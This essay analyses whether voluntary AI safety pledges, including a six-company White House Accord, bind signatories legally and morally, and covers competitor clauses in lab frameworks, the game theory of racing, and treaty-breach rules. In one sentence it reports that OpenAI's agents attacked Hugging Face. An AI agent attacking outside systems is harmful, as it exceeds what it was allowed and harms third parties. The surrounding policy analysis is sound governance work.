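A promise that fails as a contract can still have legal consequences if somebody acts on it, under what American courts call promissory estoppel. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a promise is enforceable if the promisor should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or hold back, it does so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The person who relied on the promise may be its recipient or a third party. A court can limit the remedy, for example to the money lost. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, so the American rule is the relevant one for the Accord.

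An American newspaper case shows that promissory estoppel can make someone liable for breaking a promise that was understood only as a moral commitment. In 1982, Dan Cohen, who was working for a candidate's campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about a rival politician after they promised not to name him. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. The Minnesota Supreme Court first held in 1990 that there was no contract, reasoning that reporters and their sources do not think in terms of offers and acceptances, and that both sides understand a promise of anonymity as a moral commitment. But after the federal Supreme Court ruled that the freedom of the press did not protect the newspapers from such a claim, the Minnesota court upheld an award of $200,000 on the basis of promissory estoppel. A signatory of the Accord should therefore not assume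 that a "morally binding" commitment carries no legal risk.

Cohen, however, had a definite promise, made to him personally, and a loss that followed within hours. Claims based on a company's public statements usually lack one of these. In 1993, a Michigan trial judge ordered General Motors to keep making cars at its Willow Run plant because the company had obtained tax reductions from Ypsilanti Township while talking about jobs there. The state's Court of Appeals reversed the order. It held that the company had expressed the hopes and expectations usual for businesses seeking tax relief, and had not promised to stay.

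Suppose a signatory dismisses its auditor in the spring. Several groups might claim that they had relied on the Accord, and their chances of success would differ.

The federal government might claim that it held back from regulating because the companies had agreed to police themselves. That claim is weak on the known facts, because the president had already rejected regulation on the morning of the signing, before anyone signed.

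If another signatory spent money on audits because its rivals promised to do the same, it would have difficulty basing a claim on that spending, since it had promised the audits itself and would owe them anyway. It would have a better claim if it had done something extra in reliance on the others, such as delaying a profitable model on the understanding that every competitor's safeguards would be under outside review. Even then, it would have to show that the departing company should have expected the delay.

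An auditing firm that hired specialists and turned away other clients might have a stronger claim, especially after the December milestones set a date for the companies to hire auditors. But unless a company had already engaged the firm, it would have relied only on a general prospect of business. If a company had engaged it, the firm would enforce that contract instead.

The signatories themselves had customers in mind. In the passage that Republic World summarises, they wrote that the four layers will give each company, "its customers, and the public" confidence that the technology works as intended. That makes it hard for a signatory to deny that it expected customers to take notice. A hospital that chose one developer's model because of the promised audits, and then had to replace it at its own expense, would have part of a case. It would still have to show that it chose the model because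 of the Accord, and that a loosely worded sentence about all six companies was definite enough to rely on. Consumer-protection law may offer such customers an easier route.

Unlike the other tests, promissory estoppel gives a result that changes over time. On the day of the signing, nobody had relied on the commitment. A sudden exit becomes harder to defend with each month that a hospital builds on an audited model or a competitor delays a launch, even if the text stays the same.

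### The case for and against a binding intention

The case for a binding intention rests on what the signatories did and said as much as on the text. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which shows that signing was a choice, and it was evidently more than a courtesy to the host. The next day Mark Zuckerberg wrote on X, in a post that The Western Journal reproduces, that the leaders of the American laboratories "have committed to implementing" the controls and several layers of audits, and that this should give people more confidence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball. People who cite a commitment as a reason for greater public confidence cannot easily deny later that it existed.

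The Accord's brevity would not defeat the claim either, because a short document that business people sign and announce can bind them. In the 1980s, Pennzoil and the owners of Getty Oil signed a short memorandum and announced an agreement in principle, with a full contract to follow. Getty's owners then sold to Texaco. A Texas jury found that the owners had already intended to bind themselves to Pennzoil, and it awarded Pennzoil more than $10 billion from Texaco for interfering with the agreement.

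On the other side, some of those present regarded the terms as unfinished. Basu reports that Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and he told reporters that "the mechanism, how we address those risks, is still under discussion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", although the text assigns the grading to an independent auditor. If two of the six signatories could describe the central duty so differently within hours of signing, it is fair to doubt that they had a common obligation in mind. Basu also called the pact "deliberately light-touch", and the president was still only "thinking about" a committee to oversee it. The Getty memorandum, by contrast, set a price and listed the parties who would be paid.

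These objections are convincing on legal force, and the tests largely lead to the same conclusion. The honour-clause cases, the British labour rule and the decision on Mali all weigh against finding an enforceable contract. American contract law leaves a small chance of enforcement, because the companies never wrote that they wanted to keep the courts out, but a claimant would still have to overcome the word "should" and the vagueness of the duties. Only promissory estoppel offers a realistic basis for a lawsuit, and only for someone with a specific loss.

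The objections are less convincing as arguments against an obligation. Amodei's remark concerned how the companies would address the risks, and people often commit to a result before they have worked out the method. Under the objective test, the closing sentence favours an undertaking. The president's phrase "morally binding" favours one too, as does the rule in Nuclear Tests, at least on having an outside auditor and the other three layers at all. The Ford decision is compatible with this, since the judge denied the agreements legal force but still called them undertakings. The tests give different results mainly on details, such as how deep an audit must go, and on those a signatory has a good deal of discretion.

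A company that leaves the Accord can therefore fairly tell its critics that they have no contract to enforce, but it would have a much weaker case if it claimed that it had never committed to anything.

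## Whether one party may end a shared promise alone

A company that leaves a joint safety commitment could wrong the other signatories even if no court would enforce the commitment. Philosophers disagree about what people who undertake something together owe one another. Depending on who is right, the company may need the others' permission to leave, or it may owe them only a warning, some compensation or nothing.

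An invented example illustrates the differences. In January, three developers called Arden, Brook and Calder jointly announce that they will not release any model that can do AI research unsupervised for days until outside evaluators have approved its safeguards. Arden and Brook each shelve a finished model of this kind, and by June each has lost about $300 million in sales. Calder has no such model until June, when it finishes one and wants to leave the agreement and release it. The agreement has no exit clause, and all three have kept to it so far.

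### Gilbert on joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives the strictest answer, which is that Calder cannot end its commitment alone. Her argument starts in *Walking Together* (1990), which asks what distinguishes two people out for a walk together from two people who happen to be walking side by side. If Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and Jack draws ahead, Sue may tell him off. She would not be entitled to do so if each merely wanted to walk beside the other, even if each had told the other so. Leaving her behind might then be foolish or unkind, but Jack would not owe it to her to wait.

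In Gilbert's view, Jack owes this to Sue because the two have a joint commitment. To form one, each must openly express a readiness to be committed together with the other, and this must be common knowledge, which roughly means that it is out in the open between them. It is enough that Jack asks if he may join Sue and she answers that she would like some company. Neither is committed until both have spoken. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Gilbert's 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, each party must also be aware that forming the commitment will change what it owes the other.

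The result is a single commitment that applies to the parties as a unit, and each party's part derives from it. *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (Gilbert 1993) compares it to a string that two people hold taut, which neither could do alone. Because each party helped decide what all of them are to do, each has the authority to demand that the others do it. For Gilbert, owing someone an action simply means that the person has the standing to demand it and to rebuke you if you fail.

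The same structure explains why no party can withdraw from a joint commitment on its own. A private decision binds a person only until she changes her mind, but a joint commitment binds every party until all of them agree to end it.

Gilbert treats everyday agreements as joint commitments too. In one example, Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Gilbert thinks they have made one joint decision with two parts, which takes effect for both at once and ends for both if either breaks it. She rejects the usual philosophical view that they have exchanged promises, because two promises would be independent, and Jane's would stand even if Mike broke his.

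Most AI pledges are parallel, but parallel promises can still form a joint commitment. Mike and Jane have one even though their tasks are separate. The signatories of the White House Accord could therefore have a joint commitment even though each hires its own auditor, and the single text and the title "Joint Commitment" are consistent with this. Chief executives can sign for their companies, since Gilbert allows parties to commit themselves through an agreed process such as one person's decision. Anthropic's pledge of 12 September fits less well, because Anthropic did not wait for any other company to express its readiness. The pledge may still be a promise, but not one that Anthropic and its rivals made together and could jointly cancel.

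Under this account, Calder needs the consent of both Arden and Brook, and a warning is not enough. In Gilbert (2022), *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, José is walking to the bank with Marta when he tells her he is going back home. He has been open with her, but she may well feel that he should have asked. Arden and Brook could attach conditions to their consent, such as three more months of restraint or a share of Calder's revenue. If Arden agreed and Brook refused, Calder would still be committed.

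Gilbert makes an exception for "special background understandings", and a departing company would probably rely on it. In her example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks with him for as long as it suits them both, so she may stop whenever she likes. A company could argue that everyone sees voluntary AI pledges the same way, and quote MIT Technology Review's remark that companies can always opt out. But the understanding has to exist between the parties, and neither a journalist's opinion nor an assumption that one company never mentioned to the others creates it.

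In the second half of the example, Patty asks how far Fred is going, hears that he is going to Central Park and says that she will go there too. Gilbert thinks that this new plan might need Fred's agreement, which he gives. By her general rule, the two would then be walking to the park together, much as José and Marta were walking to the bank, so Patty would presumably need his agreement to stop earlier. The White House commitments of 2023 had a similar endpoint, since the companies said they intended them to last until regulations arrived. This makes it harder to compare those commitments to a walk that anyone could end at will. The comparison is slightly easier to make for the Accord, which names no endpoint.

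### Bratman's objection

Michael Bratman of Stanford University agrees that people who act together usually owe one another something, but he denies that acting together creates the obligation. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he builds shared intention out of individuals' ordinary intentions. Each person intends that they act together, and that this happen partly through the other's intention. Their detailed plans fit together, and each adjusts to what the other does. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does, and all of this is more or less in the open.

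Members of a string quartet meet these conditions when they play. A cellist who still intends to perform the piece with the others but knowingly ruins it acts irrationally, because her actions conflict with her own plan. Showing that she also wronged the violist would require a separate moral principle, which Bratman thinks one would have to defend on its merits.

His examples are meant to show that people can share an intention without any such obligation. In one, two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, sing a duet after each has told the other "no obligations". In another, one person forces or tricks another into taking part. In a third, a group commits torture together, and it is hard to believe that a torturer who stops owes the others an apology. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) conceded that someone may be justifiably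 surprised when a partner drops out without warning, but he distinguished disappointing an expectation from violating an entitlement. He also mentioned a comparison with employment at will, the American rule under which either side can generally end a job at any time.

If Bratman is right, the shared plan does not in itself require anything of Calder. Once Calder has openly changed its mind, its release isn't irrational either, because Calder no longer has the intention that the release would contradict. Gilbert objects that this makes shared activity unstable, since participants could quit whenever something better came along. That instability is a good reason for developers to want a firmer commitment, but it doesn't prove that they have made one.

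Bratman's objection helps Calder less than it first appears to, because Bratman accepts that obligations are common in shared activity and traces them to promises, assurances and reliance. Unlike people singing a duet, Arden, Brook and Calder made a public announcement so that each would feel safe in giving up sales. Companies that do this usually want the others to count on them. Bratman would therefore have to ask what follows from giving an assurance, which is the central question in T. M. Scanlon's theory.

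### Scanlon on assurance

Scanlon, a moral philosopher at Harvard, gave his fullest account of promises in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His main principle, the principle of fidelity, applies when one person intentionally leads another to expect that he will do something unless she agrees otherwise. If he knows that she wants this assurance, acts in order to give it, and has good reason to think he has succeeded, and both of them know all this, then he must do what he said unless she releases him or he has some special justification.

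A promise can be binding even if the other person loses nothing when it is broken. In Scanlon's Guilty Secret case, someone promises not to repeat an embarrassing story about a man. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, points out that the man would have done nothing differently without the promise. The promise gives him assurance.

The notes also contrast fidelity, which requires a person to do what he promised, with weaker principles of Scanlon's that allow him to give a warning instead. Under one of these, a person who has carelessly or deliberately led someone to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent her from suffering a serious loss as a result. He can do what she expects, warn her in time or compensate her afterwards.

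What Calder said in January determines which principle applies. If it told Arden and Brook that they could count on it, knowing that they would not hold back otherwise, the principle of fidelity applies. Calder must then keep its model back unless both companies free it from the commitment, which is almost the same result as Gilbert's. If the announcement only described what the three companies expected to do, the weaker principle applies. A warning in June would let Arden and Brook release their own models and stop losing money, but each would already have lost $300 million. Calder might owe compensation for the part of that loss that its own statements caused, which would be little in Arden's case if Arden would have shelved its model anyway.

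A third possibility is that Calder never meant to hold anything back and joined only to keep its rivals off the market. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee 2010) reproduces another of Scanlon's principles, which forbids getting someone to make a sacrifice by leading her to expect something in return that one does not intend to give. If Calder did this, it wronged the others when it signed, and leaving with proper notice would not put that right.

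Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued that Scanlon's theory is circular. Arden feels assured because it believes that Calder has an obligation, but Calder has the obligation only if Arden feels assured. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Under the unrevised theory, an AI developer with such a poor record that no rival believed its pledge could say that it had never assured anyone, and so would owe less than an honest developer that used the same words. Encarnacion revises the theory to avoid such results. Any version fit for judging these pledges would have to do the same, because a company shouldn't be able to use its own unreliability as an excuse.

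### Fair play

The last of the main views bases the obligation on having benefited from others' restraint, whatever the parties said. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed the idea into a principle of fairness, which binds a person only if the arrangement is just and they accepted its benefits voluntarily.

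Calder benefited from January to June because customers who might have bought Arden's or Brook's new models had to choose among weaker ones, including Calder's. Arden and Brook took all the losses from an arrangement that Calder had also joined. Fairness would therefore require Calder to take its turn, perhaps by holding back its own model for about five months or accepting a similar loss. After that, it could leave without anyone's consent. Fair play thus specifies how much Calder owes, which neither Gilbert's account nor Scanlon's does.

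Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that the principle would let people impose obligations on their neighbours by doing them favours. In his example, the residents of a neighbourhood take turns running a public address system that broadcasts music and stories. You have enjoyed listening, and now they tell you it is your turn. Nozick thought you had no obligation to take it. A. John Simmons later distinguished between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. That distinction largely answers the objection in Calder's case, because Calder joined the arrangement and helped to announce it. The objection is stronger in the case of a fourth developer that never joined but sold more because the others were holding back.

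Gilbert doubts that fair play adds much among people who have already agreed. She argues in *Obligation and Joint Commitment* (1999) that some of the central situations in which Hart found obligations also involve joint commitments. This may be true of the three developers, but Calder could still discharge a duty of fairness on its own, whereas it would need the others to release it from a joint commitment.

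The views come further apart if one changes the facts.

| View | Calder leaves in June, as described | Calder leaves in the first week, before anyone has shelved a model | The announcement allowed any company to leave at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | Consent of Arden and Brook | Consent of Arden and Brook | Nothing |
| Bratman | Nothing for the shared plan itself; whatever the norms on assurance and reliance require | The same | Nothing for the shared plan itself |
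| Scanlon, if the companies assured one another | Consent, or a special justification | Consent, or a special justification | Nothing, since no one gave an assurance of staying |
| Scanlon, if they only created expectations | Warning, and compensation for losses already suffered | Warning | Warning, if leaving suddenly would cause a serious loss |
| Fair play | A comparable share of restraint | Nothing | Nothing, since leaving is within the rules |

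In the second case, where Arden and Brook have lost nothing, Gilbert's requirement of consent is less harsh than it looks. Calder would only have to telephone them to ask, and partners with nothing yet at stake have little reason to refuse. In June, the requirement is more demanding but also easier to justify. Arden and Brook gave up a great deal on the understanding that all three would hold back, so it is reasonable for them to have a say in when that ends.

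### Pressure, vagueness and harm

A signatory might argue that it owes nothing because it signed under political pressure. Many philosophers hold that a coerced agreement does not bind, but Gilbert disagrees. In her 1993 article, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Ben still decides to agree and knows what he is agreeing to, so Gilbert thinks he has a real obligation, though he may be right not to fulfill it.

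Scanlon's principle is usually understood to require a voluntary statement, so Ben would not be bound. John Deigh has questioned this requirement by pointing to wartime surrender, which seems to bind soldiers even though they offer it under threat. According to Pomona College's notes on his argument, extending the principle to cover surrender would implausibly forbid armies to deceive each other.

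We can judge the AI companies' pledge without settling Ben's case, because nobody forced them to sign at gunpoint. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch and did not sign. Any pressure also came from the government, while much of the harm from leaving would fall on rivals who had kept their side. American contract law makes a similar distinction: a person whom an outsider forced into a contract may still have to keep it if the other party relied on it in good faith and had no reason to know of the threat. The comparison is imperfect, since the six signatories attended the same lunch and could see whatever pressure there was. If pressure does weaken a pledge, the government that applied it has the most reason to regret doing so. Eric Chwang argues that coercing a promise is a much less reliable way to get something done than either forcing the act itself or obtaining the promise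 freely.

Vague commitments are a more serious problem for Scanlon than for Gilbert. Nobody can feel assured of a particular kind of audit if the text describes none. Gilbert's walkers, however, have an imprecise duty to begin with. When Jack draws ahead, he must do something such as stop, slow down or ask Sue if she is tired, but she cannot insist on any one of these. On Gilbert's account, then, a company with a vague commitment may choose its methods and has a reason to discuss them with the others, but it may not do nothing.

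Sometimes keeping a promise would cause harm that nobody foresaw. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks hits hospitals in June, and Calder's model is the only one that can find the weaknesses quickly. None of these philosophers would require Calder to leave the hospitals undefended. Scanlon's principle allows breaking a promise when there is a special justification, and Gilbert thinks one may break an agreement to attend a party to save a life. She adds that the agreement remains in force even then. Calder would still owe Arden and Brook an explanation, and it should ask for their consent first if there is time. The emergency also justifies only what it requires. Calder could give the model to the hospitals' security teams without selling it to everyone or leaving the agreement.

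A company might instead say that it cannot continue, for instance because it would run out of money. Gilbert notes that people accept this plea without expecting the speaker to ask permission, which makes it powerful "whether used honestly or not". If Calder made this claim, Arden and Brook would be entitled to check its accounts before believing it.

### Duties to people who never signed

The claims on Calder discussed so far belong only to its partners. But the developers agreed to hold back their models to protect the public, which did not sign the agreement and cannot release anyone from it. If all three developers grew tired of waiting, they could give one another permission to stop, which would meet Gilbert's condition.

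That permission would cover only what the companies owed one another. Gilbert herself points out that nobody can cancel some obligations. If everyone has a duty to help preserve an endangered species of tree, no group of people can excuse one another from it. Similarly, a developer has a duty not to release a model that is likely to get people killed, whether or not it ever signed anything. That duty depends on whether the model is dangerous, so the developers cannot remove it by a vote.

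The January announcement may also have created a duty to the public. If the three companies meant to reassure the public, and people wanted that reassurance, something close to Scanlon's principle of fidelity applies. The Accord's signatories wrote that they wanted to give the public confidence, so they could hardly say that they had only one another in mind.

Scanlon's principle allows a party to end a promise with either consent or a special justification, so a duty to millions of people need not last forever just because nobody could collect their consent. Where consent is impossible, release depends entirely on the justification. A company that leaves would have to give reasons that the people exposed to the risk could be expected to accept, and give them early enough for a hospital to choose another supplier or for a legislature to act.

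A government could speak for the public to some extent, but only for its own citizens, and less convincingly if it had helped arrange the pledge and wanted to avoid embarrassment. If Arden, Brook and Calder met privately in June and unanimously dropped their agreement, none would have wronged the other two, but they might still have wronged the people they had reassured in January.

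## Whether a rival's conduct or changed circumstances justify leaving

In June, Calder might have a better reason than impatience to release its model. It might discover that Arden has broken the agreement by secretly selling a similar model since March. Or circumstances might have changed because a foreign developer outside the agreement overtook all three companies while they kept their word. Companies tend to call both situations "competition", but treaty law has a separate rule for each. Some frontier developers have also written rules about rivals into their own safety frameworks.

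### Competitor clauses in company safety frameworks

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI adopted a rule that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the rule among the improvements in the framework's second version. The full terms are in a passage on "marginal risk" in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself. They cover systems with "High" capability, which significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which creates new kinds of risk. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

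OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then change the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

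OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a pathogen from one company's model, a second company prevents little by refusing the same request. This argument is fair for safeguards against misuse, but weaker for safeguards that stop a model from acting on its own inside OpenAI's systems, because those safeguards are just as useful whatever a rival has released.

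The conditions make the rule much narrower than a general excuse about competition, but it has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold. Its leaders decide after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Second, "more protective" is easy to satisfy when the rival has almost no safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a reckless rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the last condition. The only remaining check would be its own assessment of the overall risk. A third company with the same rule could do the same, so both could end up just above the worst company in the field.

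Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this rule. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and that part of the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce an adjustment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objected more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about the level of assurance.

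In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which explains that rating, still linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the rule on rivals was apparently still in force.

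Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the pledge as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with two lists. One contains the precautions that Anthropic expects to take whatever other companies do. The other recommends stronger precautions for the whole industry, which Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following on its own. It separately committed to following them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

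Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, adds a reason that has less to do with rivals. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because it might then have to pause.

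Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because of what rivals might do, not because of anything a particular rival had done.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Those warnings became broader over time. In 2023, Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Karnofsky also accepted that readers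 could easily have taken the policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Many readers had taken it that way. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which a company delays a model if its safeguards are not ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read into this an unspoken exception for when other groups are not also delaying. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credited the company for announcing the change in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on and had made future coordination between laboratories and governments harder.

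The dispute is partly about two documents. Anthropic made the pause pledge unilaterally, in its own policy, and had kept the power to revise it. But it had also joined the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back a model that is too risky. That promise has no exception for what rivals do, and Anthropic could not add one to a joint text by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic has since revised its policy four more times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same reasoning about competitors.

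Google DeepMind used similar language before OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant organisations take them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to confirm what a rival had done or to stay more protective than that rival.

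These rules lead to different results when nobody can tell what a rival is doing. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards, since it could not confirm that the rival lacked comparable ones. Anthropic would keep the precautions on its own list but would not have to follow the stricter recommendations for the industry, since it could not be confident that others were following them. Google DeepMind's wording does not specify the burden of proof.

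### If racing alone pays best

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared AI laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The assurance game differs only in that each player would rather cooperate than exploit the other's cooperation. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one company in each game when two developers can either hold back or race.

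| Result for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. If the companies faced this choice only once, both would race and get 1 each. But they face it again with every generation of models, so each can threaten to race forever if the other races once.

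Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. If both companies hold back forever, each gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A company that breaks the agreement gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.5, both choices are worth 6.

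The discount factor, δ, depends on how likely the race is to continue as well as on how patient a company is. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance in each period that somebody will win the race for good, its δ cannot be higher than 0.6, however much it cares about the future. Many people in AI take the possibility of such a win seriously, because systems that help build their own successors could make a short lead permanent.

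So far, each company knows exactly when the other has broken the agreement. Now suppose that a company may leave as soon as it suspects the other of racing, and that some of these suspicions are mistaken. Let f be the chance in each period that a false alarm ends an agreement that both companies are keeping. Let c be the chance in each period that a company notices a real violation. If both race forever once either has left, restraint holds only if

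δ ≥ 1/(1 + c − 2f).

With perfect detection and no false alarms, the minimum is 0.5, as before. False alarms raise the minimum because a company that expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway has less to lose by breaking it today. The next table compares some possible rules, using invented error rates.

| When a company may leave | False alarms per period | Violations noticed per period | Minimum δ |
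|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| On suspicion | 30% | 100% | 0.71 |
| On suspicion, with very nervous companies | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |
| On verified defection | 2% | 80% | 0.57 |

A company with a δ of 0.6 would hold back under the verification rule but not under either suspicion rule, even though verification misses a fifth of all violations. With these payoffs, an extra percentage point of false alarms does twice as much damage as an extra point of missed violations. Under the most easily triggered rule, the agreement would work only among companies that valued the distant future as much as the present.

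The formula also ignores dishonest claims. A company that wants to race for its own reasons can always say it suspects a rival of a violation, and outsiders can't easily disprove that. If leaving requires a verified violation, the company has to produce evidence that others can check.

Verification requires someone who can see inside the rival company, which the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could do. In a review of Amodei's second essay on pacing, Zvi praised the promise but wrote that the laboratories were not providing the full employee-like access they had announced, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. An evaluator who sees only some of a company's training runs has a lower c and can reassure the company's rivals less.

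Alternatively, the trigger could be an event that everyone hears about. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and notify one another whenever a model fails. They would all then pause related work until they had adequate precautions. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so a company could still ignore a notification. But developers would at least know when the others were supposed to be pausing, so they would have less reason to suspect one another.

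### If each would hold back as long as the others did

The companies may be more willing to cooperate than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. Axios quoted Sam Altman saying that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to adapt, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, calling for coordination to slow down. Anthropic made its stricter commitments depend on confidence that others are complying, which would make little sense for a company that most wanted to race while others held back. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If these statements are sincere, the companies' situation is closer to an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate if the others do.

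In that game, companies will hold back without being threatened if they trust one another enough. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. Below that, even a company that prefers mutual restraint will race, because the risk of being the only one to hold back is too high.

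A right to leave on suspicion can push p below this point. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance its rival intends to hold back. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. But if the rival may leave on suspicion, and there is a 20% chance that a false alarm will make it leave, the chance that it actually holds back is only 64%. Racing is now slightly better, at 2.64 against 2.56. If leaving required verification and the chance of a false alarm were only 5%, the chance that the rival holds back would be 76%, and holding back would again be better. The agreement can therefore fail without either company becoming more hostile, because each expects that the other might leave over a false alarm.

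Holding back is harder to justify in a larger group. If it makes sense for one of the Accord's six signatories only when all five others do it too, and their decisions are independent, each of the five must be about 92% likely to comply for the chance that they all comply to reach two-thirds. One company with a poor record could lead the other five to race. This is a reason to let a signatory respond to one company's violation without ending its agreement with the rest.

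Amodei's strategy for Anthropic can be read as an attempt to change the payoffs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract good employees, so other companies copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The prisoner's dilemma above would become an assurance game if careless companies lost enough staff and customers to reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 3. Zvi replied that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field for this to work well, and so encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

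### When another party breaks a treaty

International law has dealt with similar problems for much longer. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may respond to another's "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without a legal basis or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may cite the breach as a ground for ending or suspending it.

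A single state has fewer options when a treaty has more than two parties. If one party commits a material breach, the others may end the treaty only if they all agree. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other innocent party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, since a state cannot safely keep destroying its weapons while another is rebuilding.

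The agreement between Arden, Brook and Calder is much like a disarmament treaty. If Arden had been selling its model since March, Calder could reasonably release its own. By analogy with Article 60, though, Calder would only be suspending its restraint, and it could not end the whole agreement without Brook's consent.

The Accord's main duties do not work this way. A signatory with no outside auditor after the December deadline would have violated an essential provision, but each signatory's audit is a separate promise, and the other five could still keep theirs. They would be at a slight competitive disadvantage, since they would be paying for something that the sixth was not. That is hardly a radical change, and it would more easily justify a complaint or a demand at the signatories' next meeting than a decision by the other five to dismiss their own auditors.

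Article 60 also has an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. A state may not suspend these in response to a breach, so one army that mistreats prisoners does not free the other to do the same. This principle is useful for AI safety because the people whom a safeguard protects are usually not the ones who broke the agreement. If a rival removed its protection against helping to make biological weapons, a developer that did the same in reply would endanger the public a second time. It would be easier to defend resuming a training run that the developer had postponed for the sake of the agreement, provided that the new model had adequate safeguards. A company can threaten retaliation, as the prisoner's dilemma requires, without becoming as dangerous as its rival, because it only needs to be able to take away the advantage that the rival was getting from the company's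 restraint.

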